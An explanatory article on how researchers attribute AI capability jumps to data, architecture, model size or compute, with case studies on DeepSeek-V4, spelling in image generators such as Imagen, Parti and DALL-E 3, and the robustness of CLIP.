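# Attributing AI capability jumps to data, architecture, model size or compute

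## What it takes to say which design choice caused a capability

Attributing a capability jump means identifying which changes between two AI systems made the newer one markedly more capable. This is hard because developers rarely change one thing at a time. A new model usually has new training data, more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a revised design and a different training procedure, and outsiders see only the finished product.

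The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) made several changes between its language model V3.2 and the next one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It replaced the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier words as it reads; the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training; and the connections between layers. It also extended and refiltered the training text, with a new emphasis on long documents, and increased the total number of parameters from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion. The score on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, rose from 28.3 to 55.2, but comparing the two models doesn't show which of these changes caused the increase.

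Forecasters need to know what caused a capability jump because compute, data and methods grow at different speeds and run into different limits, so crediting the wrong one leads to a wrong projection. The cause also matters to legislators because some laws impose duties based on the amount of compute used in training, which is a sensible marker of capability only to the extent that compute produces it.

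The usual candidates for the cause of a capability gain are data, architecture, encoder size, total parameter count, training method and training compute. Data covers both how much text or how many images a model learns from and how well someone chose and cleaned them. Architecture is the layout of the network. Some systems also contain a separate encoder, which turns an input such as a prompt or a picture into numbers the rest of the system can use, and a larger encoder may explain a gain by itself. The training method includes the optimizer and post-training, which is everything that follows the long first run on general data (pretraining). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It overlaps with the other candidates because a developer who adds compute has to use it for something, usually a larger model or more data.

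### Training compute and loss

For language models, researchers still use an estimate that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived from the structure of the network. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. During training the computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token, and for D tokens:

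C ≈ 6 × N × D

V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on any given token, so the compute estimate counts only those 49 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which means pretraining took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula omits post-training and the part of the attention cost that grows with the length of the text. It is accurate enough to rank models whose compute differs severalfold, but not those that differ by a tenth.

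Pretraining loss is the most common measure of how a model improves with more compute. To calculate it, researchers run the model on text it has not seen, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

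Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. The basic scaling law is

L = E + A · C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A sets the size of the part that training can still remove, and the exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their data without an E and found an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by about 0.89. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts E at 1.9 for its own data and subtracts it before fitting. The law also assumes that the developer divided the compute sensibly between parameters and tokens. It describes loss, whereas most claims about capability concern test scores, which do not always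 follow the loss closely.

### Four ways to test a cause

To say that a design choice caused a capability jump, researchers have to compare the system with a version that lacks that choice, which may not exist. They have four main ways to find out how that version would have performed, and the methods differ in what they hold constant.

In an ablation, a researcher removes one ingredient from the full system, or puts the older version back, then retrains with everything else unchanged and measures how much performance drops. Gundlach and colleagues did this on a small Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, changing the optimizer, the normalization and several other components one at a time. Keeping everything else unchanged can distort the result, because a learning rate that suits the full system may suit the altered one badly. Part of the drop is then due to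 poor tuning rather than the missing ingredient. Gundlach and colleagues had this problem with an older optimizer, SGD. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD at batch sizes above 128, but they also cite work by others in which SGD, with the right settings, performed almost as well as its modern replacement.

In a scaling sweep, developers keep the recipe the same and change the size. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, and fitted curves through the results. A sweep lets a developer estimate what the same recipe would reach with more parameters, data or compute, and check claims about new recipes. If a new model's loss lies on the old recipe's curve, scale is enough to explain the gain. If it lies clearly below the curve, something else helped. Both uses depend on the curve holding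 at the new model's size, which is often far outside the range of the sweep.

A controlled comparison consists of two or more runs that differ only in the factor under study. An ablation is a controlled comparison in which one of the runs is the full system. Other comparisons start from a plain baseline and show what the factor adds to it. Kaplan and colleagues used a controlled comparison to test the effect of the network's shape. They held the number of parameters fixed and found that a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones.

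It is hard to make training runs differ in only one factor, because the compute formula links model size, training text and compute. If a researcher doubles the parameters, the larger model either trains on the same text with twice the compute or trains on half the text with the same compute. Both designs are legitimate tests of model size, but they can produce different results, so a finding means little until the researcher says which quantities stayed the same.

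Regression over published models needs little or no new training. The researcher collects models that other people built, records their features and scores, and fits an equation that predicts the score from the features. No experimenter held anything fixed, so the equation adjusts for the recorded differences afterwards. It predicts the score to expect from a model with a different value of X, among models like those people have chosen to publish. This is an estimate of what X causes only if there is no confounder, meaning something that changed together with X and could explain the result instead.

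In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used regression to study 92 open models from 2019 to 2024. They first predicted benchmark scores from parameter count and number of training tokens alone, then added features of the architecture and data. This cut the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. Training data with 15 to 25% code seemed to give the best balance between programming and ordinary language tasks. The researchers then trained 460-million-parameter models with different shares of code, which few studies of this type do, and the results largely agreed with the regression. They still describe their main results as observational and say that causal claims need experiments.

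The caution is justified because the possible causes of past progress are often confounded. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a regression to about 231 models and noted that better algorithms and larger scale had tended to arrive together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Their equation also could not distinguish better data from algorithms that make better use of the same data. Solving either problem would require models in which one factor varies without the other, not just more models of the same kind.

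### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements measured in different units, such as a ten-point rise on a mathematics test and a 3% drop in loss, can't be compared directly. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defined a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers measure the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one by the old method and one by the new. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new model's performance. The gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the new method improves performance on that test as much as using five times the compute would.

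Under the scaling law, if a new method multiplies the reducible part of the loss by a factor r at every level of compute, the old method needs C′/C = r^(−1/a) times as much compute to match it, where a is the scaling exponent. Because a is small, a modest cut in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. A 5% cut in the reducible loss is equivalent to 2.8 times the compute if the exponent is 0.05, but only 1.7 times if it is 0.10. A researcher who misjudges the exponent will therefore misjudge the compute gain, even with perfect measurements of the loss. If the new method also changes the exponent, the gain depends on the amount of compute used.

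The size of a gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate the gains from methods that developers apply after pretraining, expressed as the multiple of training compute that would give the same improvement. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, they estimated a gain of more than 3,900 times on instruction following and no gain on many other language benchmarks. Many of their figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the compute, so the gain on those tests was at least 20 times. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, partly because the models they compared sometimes differed in other ways too.

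### When factors interact

Suppose that a developer has all the runs anyone could ask for. There are two changes, better data and a larger model, and four systems:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 40 | 45 |
| Better data | 50 | 70 |

The total gain is 30 points. How much of it was due to data?

Adding the better data to the baseline raises the score by 10 points, from 40 to 50. Removing it from the full system lowers the score by 25, from 70 to 45. Both figures are exact and come from the same table. The larger model adds 5 points to the baseline and 20 to a system that already has the better data. If we credit each factor with what it adds alone, we account for only 15 points of the 30-point gain. If we credit each with the points lost when it is removed, the total is 45, which is more than the whole gain.

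The trouble arises because the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Without an interaction, the full system would have scored 55, the baseline plus 10 plus 5. It scored 70. The other 15 points appear only when both changes are present, perhaps because the small model lacked the capacity to make full use of the better data.

One way to divide the 15 joint points comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s for sharing a joint profit among partners. The method averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. If data is added first, it gets 10 points and size gets 20. If size is added first, it gets 5 and data gets 25. The averages, 17.5 for data and 12.5 for size, are called Shapley values, and they add up to the total gain of 30. Each factor gets what it achieves alone plus half of the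 joint points. Splitting the joint points equally is a reasonable convention, but the results in the table don't require it.

So "how much was due to data" has no single answer here. A team that has the baseline and is deciding whether to pay for better data should expect to gain 10 points. A company that may have to remove that data from its finished system, for example after a copyright ruling, should expect to lose 25. The 17.5 figure is a way of dividing credit and doesn't correspond to any change someone could make. Depending on the figure used, data accounts for a third of the jump, five sixths of it or somewhat more than half, and a press release could accurately report any of these shares.

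Interactions can also make a combined gain smaller than the separate gains imply. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements to language models one at a time, and the product of the separate compute-equivalent gains was 21.7. When they put all the improvements into one model, the measured gain was 7.9. The effects of several changes presumably overlapped, so anyone who combines gains from published ablations to explain a jump is likely to overestimate the changes' combined effect.

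Each added change doubles the number of systems needed. Two changes need four systems, three need eight, and ten need 1,024, which no developer will train at full size. Researchers therefore tend to compute Shapley values from a fitted equation instead of from real runs, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Any error in the equation carries over to the share assigned to each factor. The shares also depend on which two models are compared. The share for algorithms was 71% for one pair of well-known classifiers and 25% for another.

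The published results for DeepSeek-V4 don't fully separate the effect of model size from that of the new data and design. Besides V4-Pro, DeepSeek trained the smaller V4-Flash with largely the same recipe and almost as much text. Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, against 37 billion in the older V3.2. Before any post-training, Flash scored 30.1 on SimpleQA-Verified, less than two points above V3.2, and Pro scored another 25 points higher. DeepSeek attributes the difference between Flash and Pro on knowledge tests to the number of parameters. That is plausible, although Pro also had about four times the training compute. DeepSeek does not report results for a model with the old recipe at Pro's size. If such a model scored 53, size would explain nearly all of the gain, but if it scored 35, the extra size would have been useful because of the new data and design. On BigCodeBench, a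 programming test, there is no jump to explain, since Flash scored 56.8 and Pro 59.2, both below V3.2's 63.9.

### What developers test and disclose

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) checked how often developers supply the missing runs, using 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, those whose parameters anyone can download. Türkoğlu started with the 171 language-model architectures listed in Hugging Face's widely used software library on November 13, 2026, found 64 suitable reports through their documentation, and drew 40 of these at random, in proportion to the number from each period.

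Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, independently read every report. They listed each architecture or training feature that the developers presented as new and graded the evidence for it. They had to support each entry with a word-for-word quotation, which a script checked against the report. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements and judged claims that only one of the two had found.

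Twelve reports claimed no such novelty. The other 28 made 73 claims. For 19 of the claims, the developers gave a controlled comparison, with and without the new part, at the same model size, data and number of tokens. For 20, they gave a comparison in which other things also changed, and for 34 they gave no comparison. Only four of the 28 reports contained a controlled test of every claim. DeepSeek's V4 report, which was in the sample, made three claims and gave no comparison for any of them.

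These counts are less certain than they look. No human has checked the coding, and the third model's reading decided 33 of the 73 claims, including 7 of the 19 that counted as controlled. Nine of the claims came from one report, on a model called LongCat-Flash, and none of those nine had a controlled test. Türkoğlu also graded only what each report contained, and a developer may have tested a part elsewhere. DeepSeek, for example, cites separate papers for its new layer connections and its optimizer, and describes many of the parts it kept as validated in preliminary work. It concedes that keeping them all made the architecture relatively complex, and plans to find out which are essential.

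Even a controlled comparison can mislead if it rests on one run of each kind, since two runs of the same recipe will differ a little by chance. Four of the 40 reports mention more than one training run or give a spread across runs, and all four date from before 2024. Expense explains much of this, since a second run at full scale costs as much as the first.

Outsiders can seldom fill the gap. Of the reports, 29 state the number of training tokens and 12 state the compute. Where the compute is missing, anyone who knows the number of parameters and tokens can estimate it with the formula above. But Türkoğlu found only two reports that describe the mixture of training data fully enough for someone else to rebuild it, though the two AI readers also agreed least on this item. When a developer credits a jump to better data, hardly anyone outside the company can run the comparison.

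## How image generators learned to spell: text encoder, captions or scale

Several developers of image generators retrained their systems to test what had caused an improvement. In 2022 these systems could paint a convincing shop front from a written description but usually garbled the name above the door. Liu, Garrette and colleagues noted in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) that the developers of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, two of the best-known generators, had acknowledged the problem. By 2025 the better generators could fill a slide with readable text. Different developers have credited larger text encoders, larger models, encoders that read letters, and better captions, but many of the experiments behind these claims did not measure spelling.

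### From prompt to picture

Google's Imagen, from 2022, has a typical layout. The prompt first goes to a text encoder, the half of the language model T5 that processes input text. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. A separate network, a diffusion model trained to remove noise from images, then makes the picture. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the encoder's numbers at every step to steer towards what the prompt describes. The first result is 64 pixels wide, and two further networks enlarge it to 1,024.

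In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) kept T5's parameters fixed while they trained the image network. The image network therefore has to use captioned pictures to learn whatever the encoder leaves out about a word.

T5 may leave out a word's spelling. It gives each common word a single ID number and looks up that number in a table, so it receives "coffee" as one unit, or token, with no sign that the word contains two f's. It splits rarer words into several tokens, whose letters are also hidden. A language model can still learn spelling indirectly, perhaps from pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists or typing errors on the web. The image network can learn it from pictures of words, but it has to learn each token's spelling separately, from images whose captions contain that token.

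### A larger encoder or a larger image network

Saharia and colleagues ran two scaling sweeps on Imagen. In one, they trained a 300-million-parameter image network with different text encoders, including five sizes of T5. In the other, they enlarged the image network from 300 million parameters to 2 billion. They scored the results using FID and the CLIP score. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The CLIP score uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions, to measure how well a picture matches its caption. They concluded that enlarging the encoder improved both scores much more than enlarging the image network did.

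The two sweeps covered different ranges, however. The image network grew less than sevenfold, while T5 grew more than fortyfold between its Base and XXL versions alone, from 250 million parameters to 11 billion, and the sweep also included a smaller version. The result therefore doesn't show that adding a parameter to the encoder helps more than adding one to the image network. It was still useful to developers, because a fixed encoder takes little compute. They can run it over all the captions once, in advance, and store the output.

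The two sweeps don't show what improved the spelling, because their prompts were captions of everyday photographs and neither score measures spelling. A more relevant test used DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts, some of which ask for written words. Human raters compared two versions of Imagen, one using T5-XXL and the other using the text half of CLIP, which is much smaller. They preferred the T5-XXL version in all 11 categories, including the one for written words. T5 had also learned from ordinary text rather than captions, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the encoder's size from that of its training data.

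Google's other generator of 2022, Parti, provided evidence for overall scale. Parti treats a picture as a sequence of 1,024 tokens and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, trained it at four sizes on the same mixture of data:

| Parameters | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | FID |
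|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 12 | 12 | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 12 | 36 | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 12 | 36 | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 16 | 64 | 7.23 |

The largest Parti model could write "Very Deep Learning" on a road sign, which the smaller ones could not do reliably. Raters judged its pictures a better match to the prompt than the 3-billion-parameter model's in 62.7% of comparisons, and its lead was especially clear on prompts involving writing and symbols. Parti's encoder takes word pieces as input, so a generator can evidently learn to spell much better without letter-level input.

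Parti's success at rendering text in images doesn't show which part of the model had to grow. Judging by the published layer sizes, the encoder grew about fivefold between the 3-billion-parameter and 20-billion-parameter models, and the decoder, which produces the picture, grew about sevenfold. Training compute also grew. The largest model also started from a pretrained encoder, although Yu and colleagues had found that this helped only marginally at 3 billion parameters.

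Parti's step from 350 million to 750 million parameters isolates the effect of decoder size better, because the encoder stayed the same size while the decoder tripled in depth. FID fell by 3.39, about half of the total improvement from the smallest model to the largest. Enlarging only the part that produces the image therefore brought a large gain in general image quality, but nobody reported a spelling score for those two models.

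### An encoder that reads letters

Liu and colleagues, also at Google, started with a more specific hypothesis, that generators misspell because their encoders don't know how words are spelled. They first tested the encoders without any pictures. They kept each encoder fixed, trained the rest of its language model to spell out 10,000 words letter by letter, and tested it on words it had not practised. They compared T5 with ByT5, a related model that reads text as bytes, which for English means one letter at a time. These are the percentages of words spelled correctly among the most common 1% of English words:

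| Encoder | Base | Large | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (word pieces) | 14 | 12 | 50 | 66 |
| ByT5 (letters) | 97 | 95 | 97 | 98 |

T5-XXL, the encoder in Imagen, thus failed on a third of the most common words. The smaller T5 models did worse on these words than on rare ones, because 87% of the common words reach T5 as a single token. Training the encoder's own parameters as well raised T5-XXL's score on rare words from 65% to 90%, but on common words only from 66% to 68%. Training on one word can teach a model about the tokens it shares with other words, but a single-token word has no such shared tokens.

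The table also shows that the effect of encoder size depends on the encoder's input. Going from Base to XXL raised the spelling score by 52 points for T5, which has to infer spelling, but by only one for ByT5, which reads the letters directly. For spelling, then, a large encoder mostly made up for not having the letters as input.

The researchers next trained five image generators on the same pictures, for the same number of steps, changing only the encoder. Two used T5, two used ByT5, and one joined T5-XXL to a small ByT5 that added just 4.8% to the encoder's size. They asked each generator for signs, each bearing one of 500 words, made four pictures per word, and had text-recognition software read the results. The three generators with ByT5, which gave them access to individual letters, beat the two with only T5 by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and more than 30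 on the rarest. One of the three had an encoder 43% smaller than T5-XXL. The best accuracy among earlier systems was 75% on common words and 47% on rare ones, and the new models raised it to 94% and 83%.

The software's mistakes probably made the gap look smaller than it was. The researchers checked 128 pictures by hand and found that when the software reported a misspelling, the generator with the largest ByT5 had spelled the word correctly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with T5-XXL.

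The types of mistake support the same explanation. Generators with T5 sometimes wrote "fighted" for "fought", as if the encoder had passed on the meaning and tense but not the spelling. On 23 irregular verbs, they added a false "-ed" in 11% of pictures, while generators with ByT5, which sees individual letters, never did. The T5 generators also misspelled some common words in all four pictures, which the ByT5 generators never did. All the generators occasionally dropped, repeated or merged letters. Liu and colleagues attributed those mistakes to the image network, which has to shape and place the letters even when the encoder supplies the right spelling.

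This is the best-controlled evidence on the subject, but T5 and ByT5 differ in more than their access to letters. ByT5 learned from over 100 languages and from longer stretches of text. In the text-only spelling test, the researchers allowed for this by adding mT5, a multilingual model that reads word pieces. The largest mT5 spelled 71% of English words correctly, and the largest ByT5 spelled 99%. The researchers lacked the resources to train image generators with mT5 as well. However, ByT5 had read about 70 times less English than T5, which should have put it at a disadvantage on English signs, so the difference in training is unlikely to explain its lead.

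It may explain why ByT5 did worse elsewhere. On general prompts, raters thought the T5-XXL generator followed the request better than the pure ByT5 ones on 60% of prompts, even though the largest ByT5 encoder has about twice as many parameters as the T5-XXL encoder. The ByT5 generators tended to leave out objects or ignore an unusual colour. The combined encoder kept almost all of T5-XXL's ability to follow prompts, as well as the gain in spelling. Encoder size alone therefore doesn't predict how well a generator follows a prompt either, although the researchers hadn't tuned a setting that affects this.

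### Captions that mention the writing

Captions from the web often leave out the words that appear in a picture. An image generator learns little about the letters on a shop's sign from a photograph captioned "a shop on a corner", while the caption "a shop with a sign that reads BAKERY" connects the word to its shapes. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023) give this as one reason for rewriting the training captions of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's successor to DALL-E 2. They trained a captioning model to write long descriptions that included prominent words from the image.

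To test the idea, they trained three generators that were identical except for their training captions. One used the original captions. The other two used 95% synthetic captions, short for one and long for the other. Each generator trained on about a billion images, counting repeats. With original captions as test prompts, the two generators trained on synthetic captions had slightly better CLIP scores. With long synthetic captions as prompts, the lead was clearly larger. Part of that increase may come from the resemblance between the prompts and the training captions. OpenAI made use of this resemblance in DALL-E 3, where GPT-4 expands a user's short request into a long description before passing it to the generator.

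The experiment supports the claim that better captions help a generator follow prompts, but it does not test whether they help it spell. The finished DALL-E 3 changed much besides the captions. It scored 70.4% on DrawBench, against 49.0% for DALL-E 2, but Betker and colleagues warn in a footnote against crediting the captions alone for that difference, because they lacked the time and compute to ablate the other improvements.

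One of those other improvements directly affected writing. Like many generators, DALL-E 3 works on a compressed version of the picture and then expands it to full detail. OpenAI trained a new network for the expansion and found that it markedly improved fine details such as text and faces. The caption experiment did not use this network. DALL-E 3 still dropped and added letters, and the developers suspected the text encoder, T5, because its tokens represent whole words. They said they would like to try an encoder that works with characters. They credited the captions with DALL-E 3's ability to write at all, but they did not test either explanation by measuring spelling.

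Stability AI tested synthetic captions again for Stable Diffusion 3 (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). It trained two otherwise identical models for 250,000 steps, one on original captions and one on a 50/50 mix of original and synthetic captions. The mix raised the overall score from 43.3% to 49.8% on GenEval, a benchmark that covers objects, colours, numbers and positions but not written words. Most of the gain was in placing objects, counting them and giving each its own colour, while the score for colouring a single object fell slightly.

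Esser and colleagues also attributed better lettering to a new layout of the image network, in which text and image tokens have separate parameters but exchange information in both directions. The new layout beat three older ones trained on the same pictures, but the comparison again used loss, CLIP score and FID.

### Taking an encoder out of a finished model

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, two from CLIP and one from T5-XXL. T5-XXL has 4.7 billion parameters and needs a lot of memory, so Esser and colleagues checked what users would lose without it. Without retraining the model, they replaced T5's output with zeros and asked people to compare the resulting pictures with those from the complete system. If T5 made no difference, the reduced system would win half the time. It won 50% of comparisons on visual appeal, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on the accuracy of text in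 the pictures. The loss was greatest for long passages of text and very detailed prompts.

The 38% comes from an ablation at inference, in which an encoder is switched off in a finished model, so it does not show how well a model trained without that encoder would spell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete generator spells 80% of signs correctly, that it spells 50% correctly with an encoder switched off, and that a generator trained from the start without that encoder spells 65% correctly. A user who switches off the encoder loses 30 percentage points of accuracy, while a developer who leaves it out of the next model loses only 15. The user loses the other 15 points because the image network was trained to rely on an encoder that is no longer there.

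Switching off the encoder can also understate what it contributed. An image network that trains with a good encoder may learn things it otherwise would not, such as how a particular word looks on a sign, and keep some of them after the encoder is switched off. Only a second training run can show which effect is larger.

Stability AI reduced the problem of reliance by setting each encoder's output to zero, independently, 46.3% of the time during training. The combination in the test, with T5 missing and both CLIP encoders present, therefore made up 0.463 × 0.537 × 0.537, or about 13%, of the training examples. Otherwise, some of the damage would have occurred because the model had not been trained on zeroed inputs. Even so, a network trained on this combination 13% of the time may do worse with it than a network trained on nothing else.

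As with Imagen, comparing CLIP with T5 can't isolate the effect of size. Liu and colleagues retrained the generator for each encoder, which makes their experiment more relevant to developers. The smaller encoder performed better when it processed text letter by letter.

### Generators since 2025

*Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) traces the growth of text encoders from CLIP to T5-XXL and then to complete language models, while image networks grew from 860 million parameters to 12 billion. The paper then presents a way to shrink the encoder by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output of a large one. It reports no loss in image generation.

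This suggests that a generator does not need all of a large encoder's parameters while it is running. But the small encoder learned from the large one, so the result doesn't show that a small encoder could have learned as much by itself. Size may matter for learning language and much less for storing the part of that knowledge that an image generator uses.

Language models used as encoders may also be better at spelling than T5. When Liu and colleagues gave Google's language model PaLM 20 examples of the spelling task, the version with 8 billion parameters spelled between 62% and 84% of English words correctly, depending on how common the words were. The version with 62 billion parameters spelled at least 97% correctly at every level of word frequency. PaLM dates from 2022, and newer models of the same size probably spell better. A developer who replaces T5 with a language model therefore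 changes the encoder's size, training text and knowledge of spelling at once.

The remaining candidate is the training images, and the best evidence for them is a failure of the ByT5 generators. These models could follow prompts in 11 languages, including Greek, Russian and Chinese, but could not write the word for "dog" in any of those three scripts. About 95% of their training captions were in English. Liu and colleagues concluded that the image network had seldom been trained on the characters, and that writing in a new script would require many images of that script, even if the encoder represented its characters well. English writing was plentiful in the training images. In a sample of 100, about 71 contained text, and in about 60 the text matched the caption.

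Newer generators can write in Chinese, so their developers presumably supplied such pictures. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes examples of handwritten Chinese paragraphs, shop plaques and an English scene with correct text in seven places. It also reports that the part of the system that compresses and restores images, which OpenAI had improved for DALL-E 3, reconstructs small text more precisely. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on Alibaba's next version, presents a comparison in which only the new model wrote the requested Chinese text with negligible errors. These comparisons of finished systems from different companies are evidence that the newer models write better, but the models differ in pictures, captions, encoders and size, and the examples can't show which of these was responsible.

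Image generators still make mistakes when a picture contains several separate texts. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) covers CVTG-2K, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts that each ask for two to five pieces of English text in one image. Leading developers report that their models get 83% to 87% of the words right, and every system does worse as the number of texts increases. The decline probably has more to do with the image network, which has to keep the texts apart and fit them all in. Poor spelling is an unlikely cause, because an encoder that can represent the spelling of each word should do so just as well when the prompt contains five texts.

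## Image understanding: training images, captions or encoder size

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, brought a jump in image recognition and also supplied the text encoder that several image generators use to process prompts. Earlier classifiers did well on photographs like those in their training data but much worse on drawings, odd viewpoints and unfamiliar backgrounds. CLIP lost far less accuracy on such images. It differed from those classifiers in several ways at once, and its developers did not claim to know which difference was responsible. Other researchers later tested these differences separately.

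### Learning from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million captioned pictures from the internet to train CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers of the same length. Each training step compares 32,768 pictures with all of their captions, giving about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Both encoders are then adjusted so that the numbers for real pairs become more alike and the numbers for wrong pairs less alike, which is called a contrastive objective. The researchers had first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognize objects about 12 times more slowly.

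To classify a picture without labelled examples, a user writes a short prompt for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP converts the prompts and the picture into numbers, then picks the prompt whose numbers best match the picture's. On the ImageNet benchmark, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known classifier, without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs used to train ResNet-50.

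Researchers measure robustness with shifted test sets, which contain the same kinds of object as ImageNet but in different kinds of picture. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs gathered in nearly the same way, ObjectNet has objects in unusual positions and settings, ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R has art and other renditions. Classifiers that do better on ImageNet usually do better on these sets too, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Effective robustness does so:

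ρ = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Here β is a curve fitted to classifiers trained on ImageNet. It predicts their accuracy on shifted images from their accuracy on ImageNet. Most of these classifiers lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6, so its effective robustness there is roughly 6 points. Across seven shifted sets, CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

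CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness when Radford and colleagues kept its image encoder but fitted a new final classifier to ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. A good encoder was therefore not enough to make the whole system robust.

### Five candidate causes

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of its images (which kinds it contains and in what proportions), language supervision during training, language prompts at test time, and the contrastive objective. OpenAI had already found that the model's architecture and size did not affect its robustness.

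The evidence on training set size came mainly from earlier studies that trained classifiers on random fractions of a dataset. Smaller fractions lowered accuracy on the original and shifted images together, so effective robustness stayed the same. These studies are good evidence against training set size as the cause, although shrinking a dataset can't show directly what happens when it grows to 400 million images.

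Testing language supervision required a dataset with both class labels and natural captions, and no suitable one existed. Many ImageNet photographs had come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They called the result ImageNet-Captions. They trained one set of models on the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the class labels, using the same type of image encoder. These are some of their results, as percentages of images classified correctly:

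| Training signal | Share of images used | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The caption model's ImageNet accuracy lies between those of the two label models. For that level of accuracy, it does slightly worse than expected on three of the shifted sets and slightly better on ObjectNet. Captions gave no general gain in robustness when the images stayed the same. OpenAI's text encoder might have learned something useful from its much larger set of captions, but starting from that encoder added no effective robustness, although it raised ImageNet accuracy to as much as 38.3%.

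YFCC-15M is a set of about 15 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions, and CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet classifiers. Fang and colleagues built a comparison model that used very little language. They started with an encoder trained on the YFCC pictures alone to match altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, found 1.7 million pictures whose text named exactly one class, and used those names as ordinary labels. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the distribution-shifted test sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, so the benefit seems to come from the YFCC images, with or without a language model.

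Prompts were easier to test because changing them requires no retraining. In over a hundred experiments, the researchers varied the wording, the class names and the number of prompts, and surrounded the class names with random words. Some versions had higher effective robustness, but only because their ImageNet accuracy had fallen. Mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses produced the same effect.

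Several models trained on ImageNet with a contrastive objective, which had them compare pictures with one another, showed little or no effective robustness. This result tests contrastive learning in general, but CLIP compares pictures with captions, so the ImageNet-Captions experiment is the more direct evidence.

This attribution is more convincing than most because the researchers tested the competing explanations as well as the one they favoured. They also varied the two main candidates, captions and training images, separately. Switching from labels to captions on the same images made little difference, but changing the images made a large difference whether the model was trained on labels or captions.

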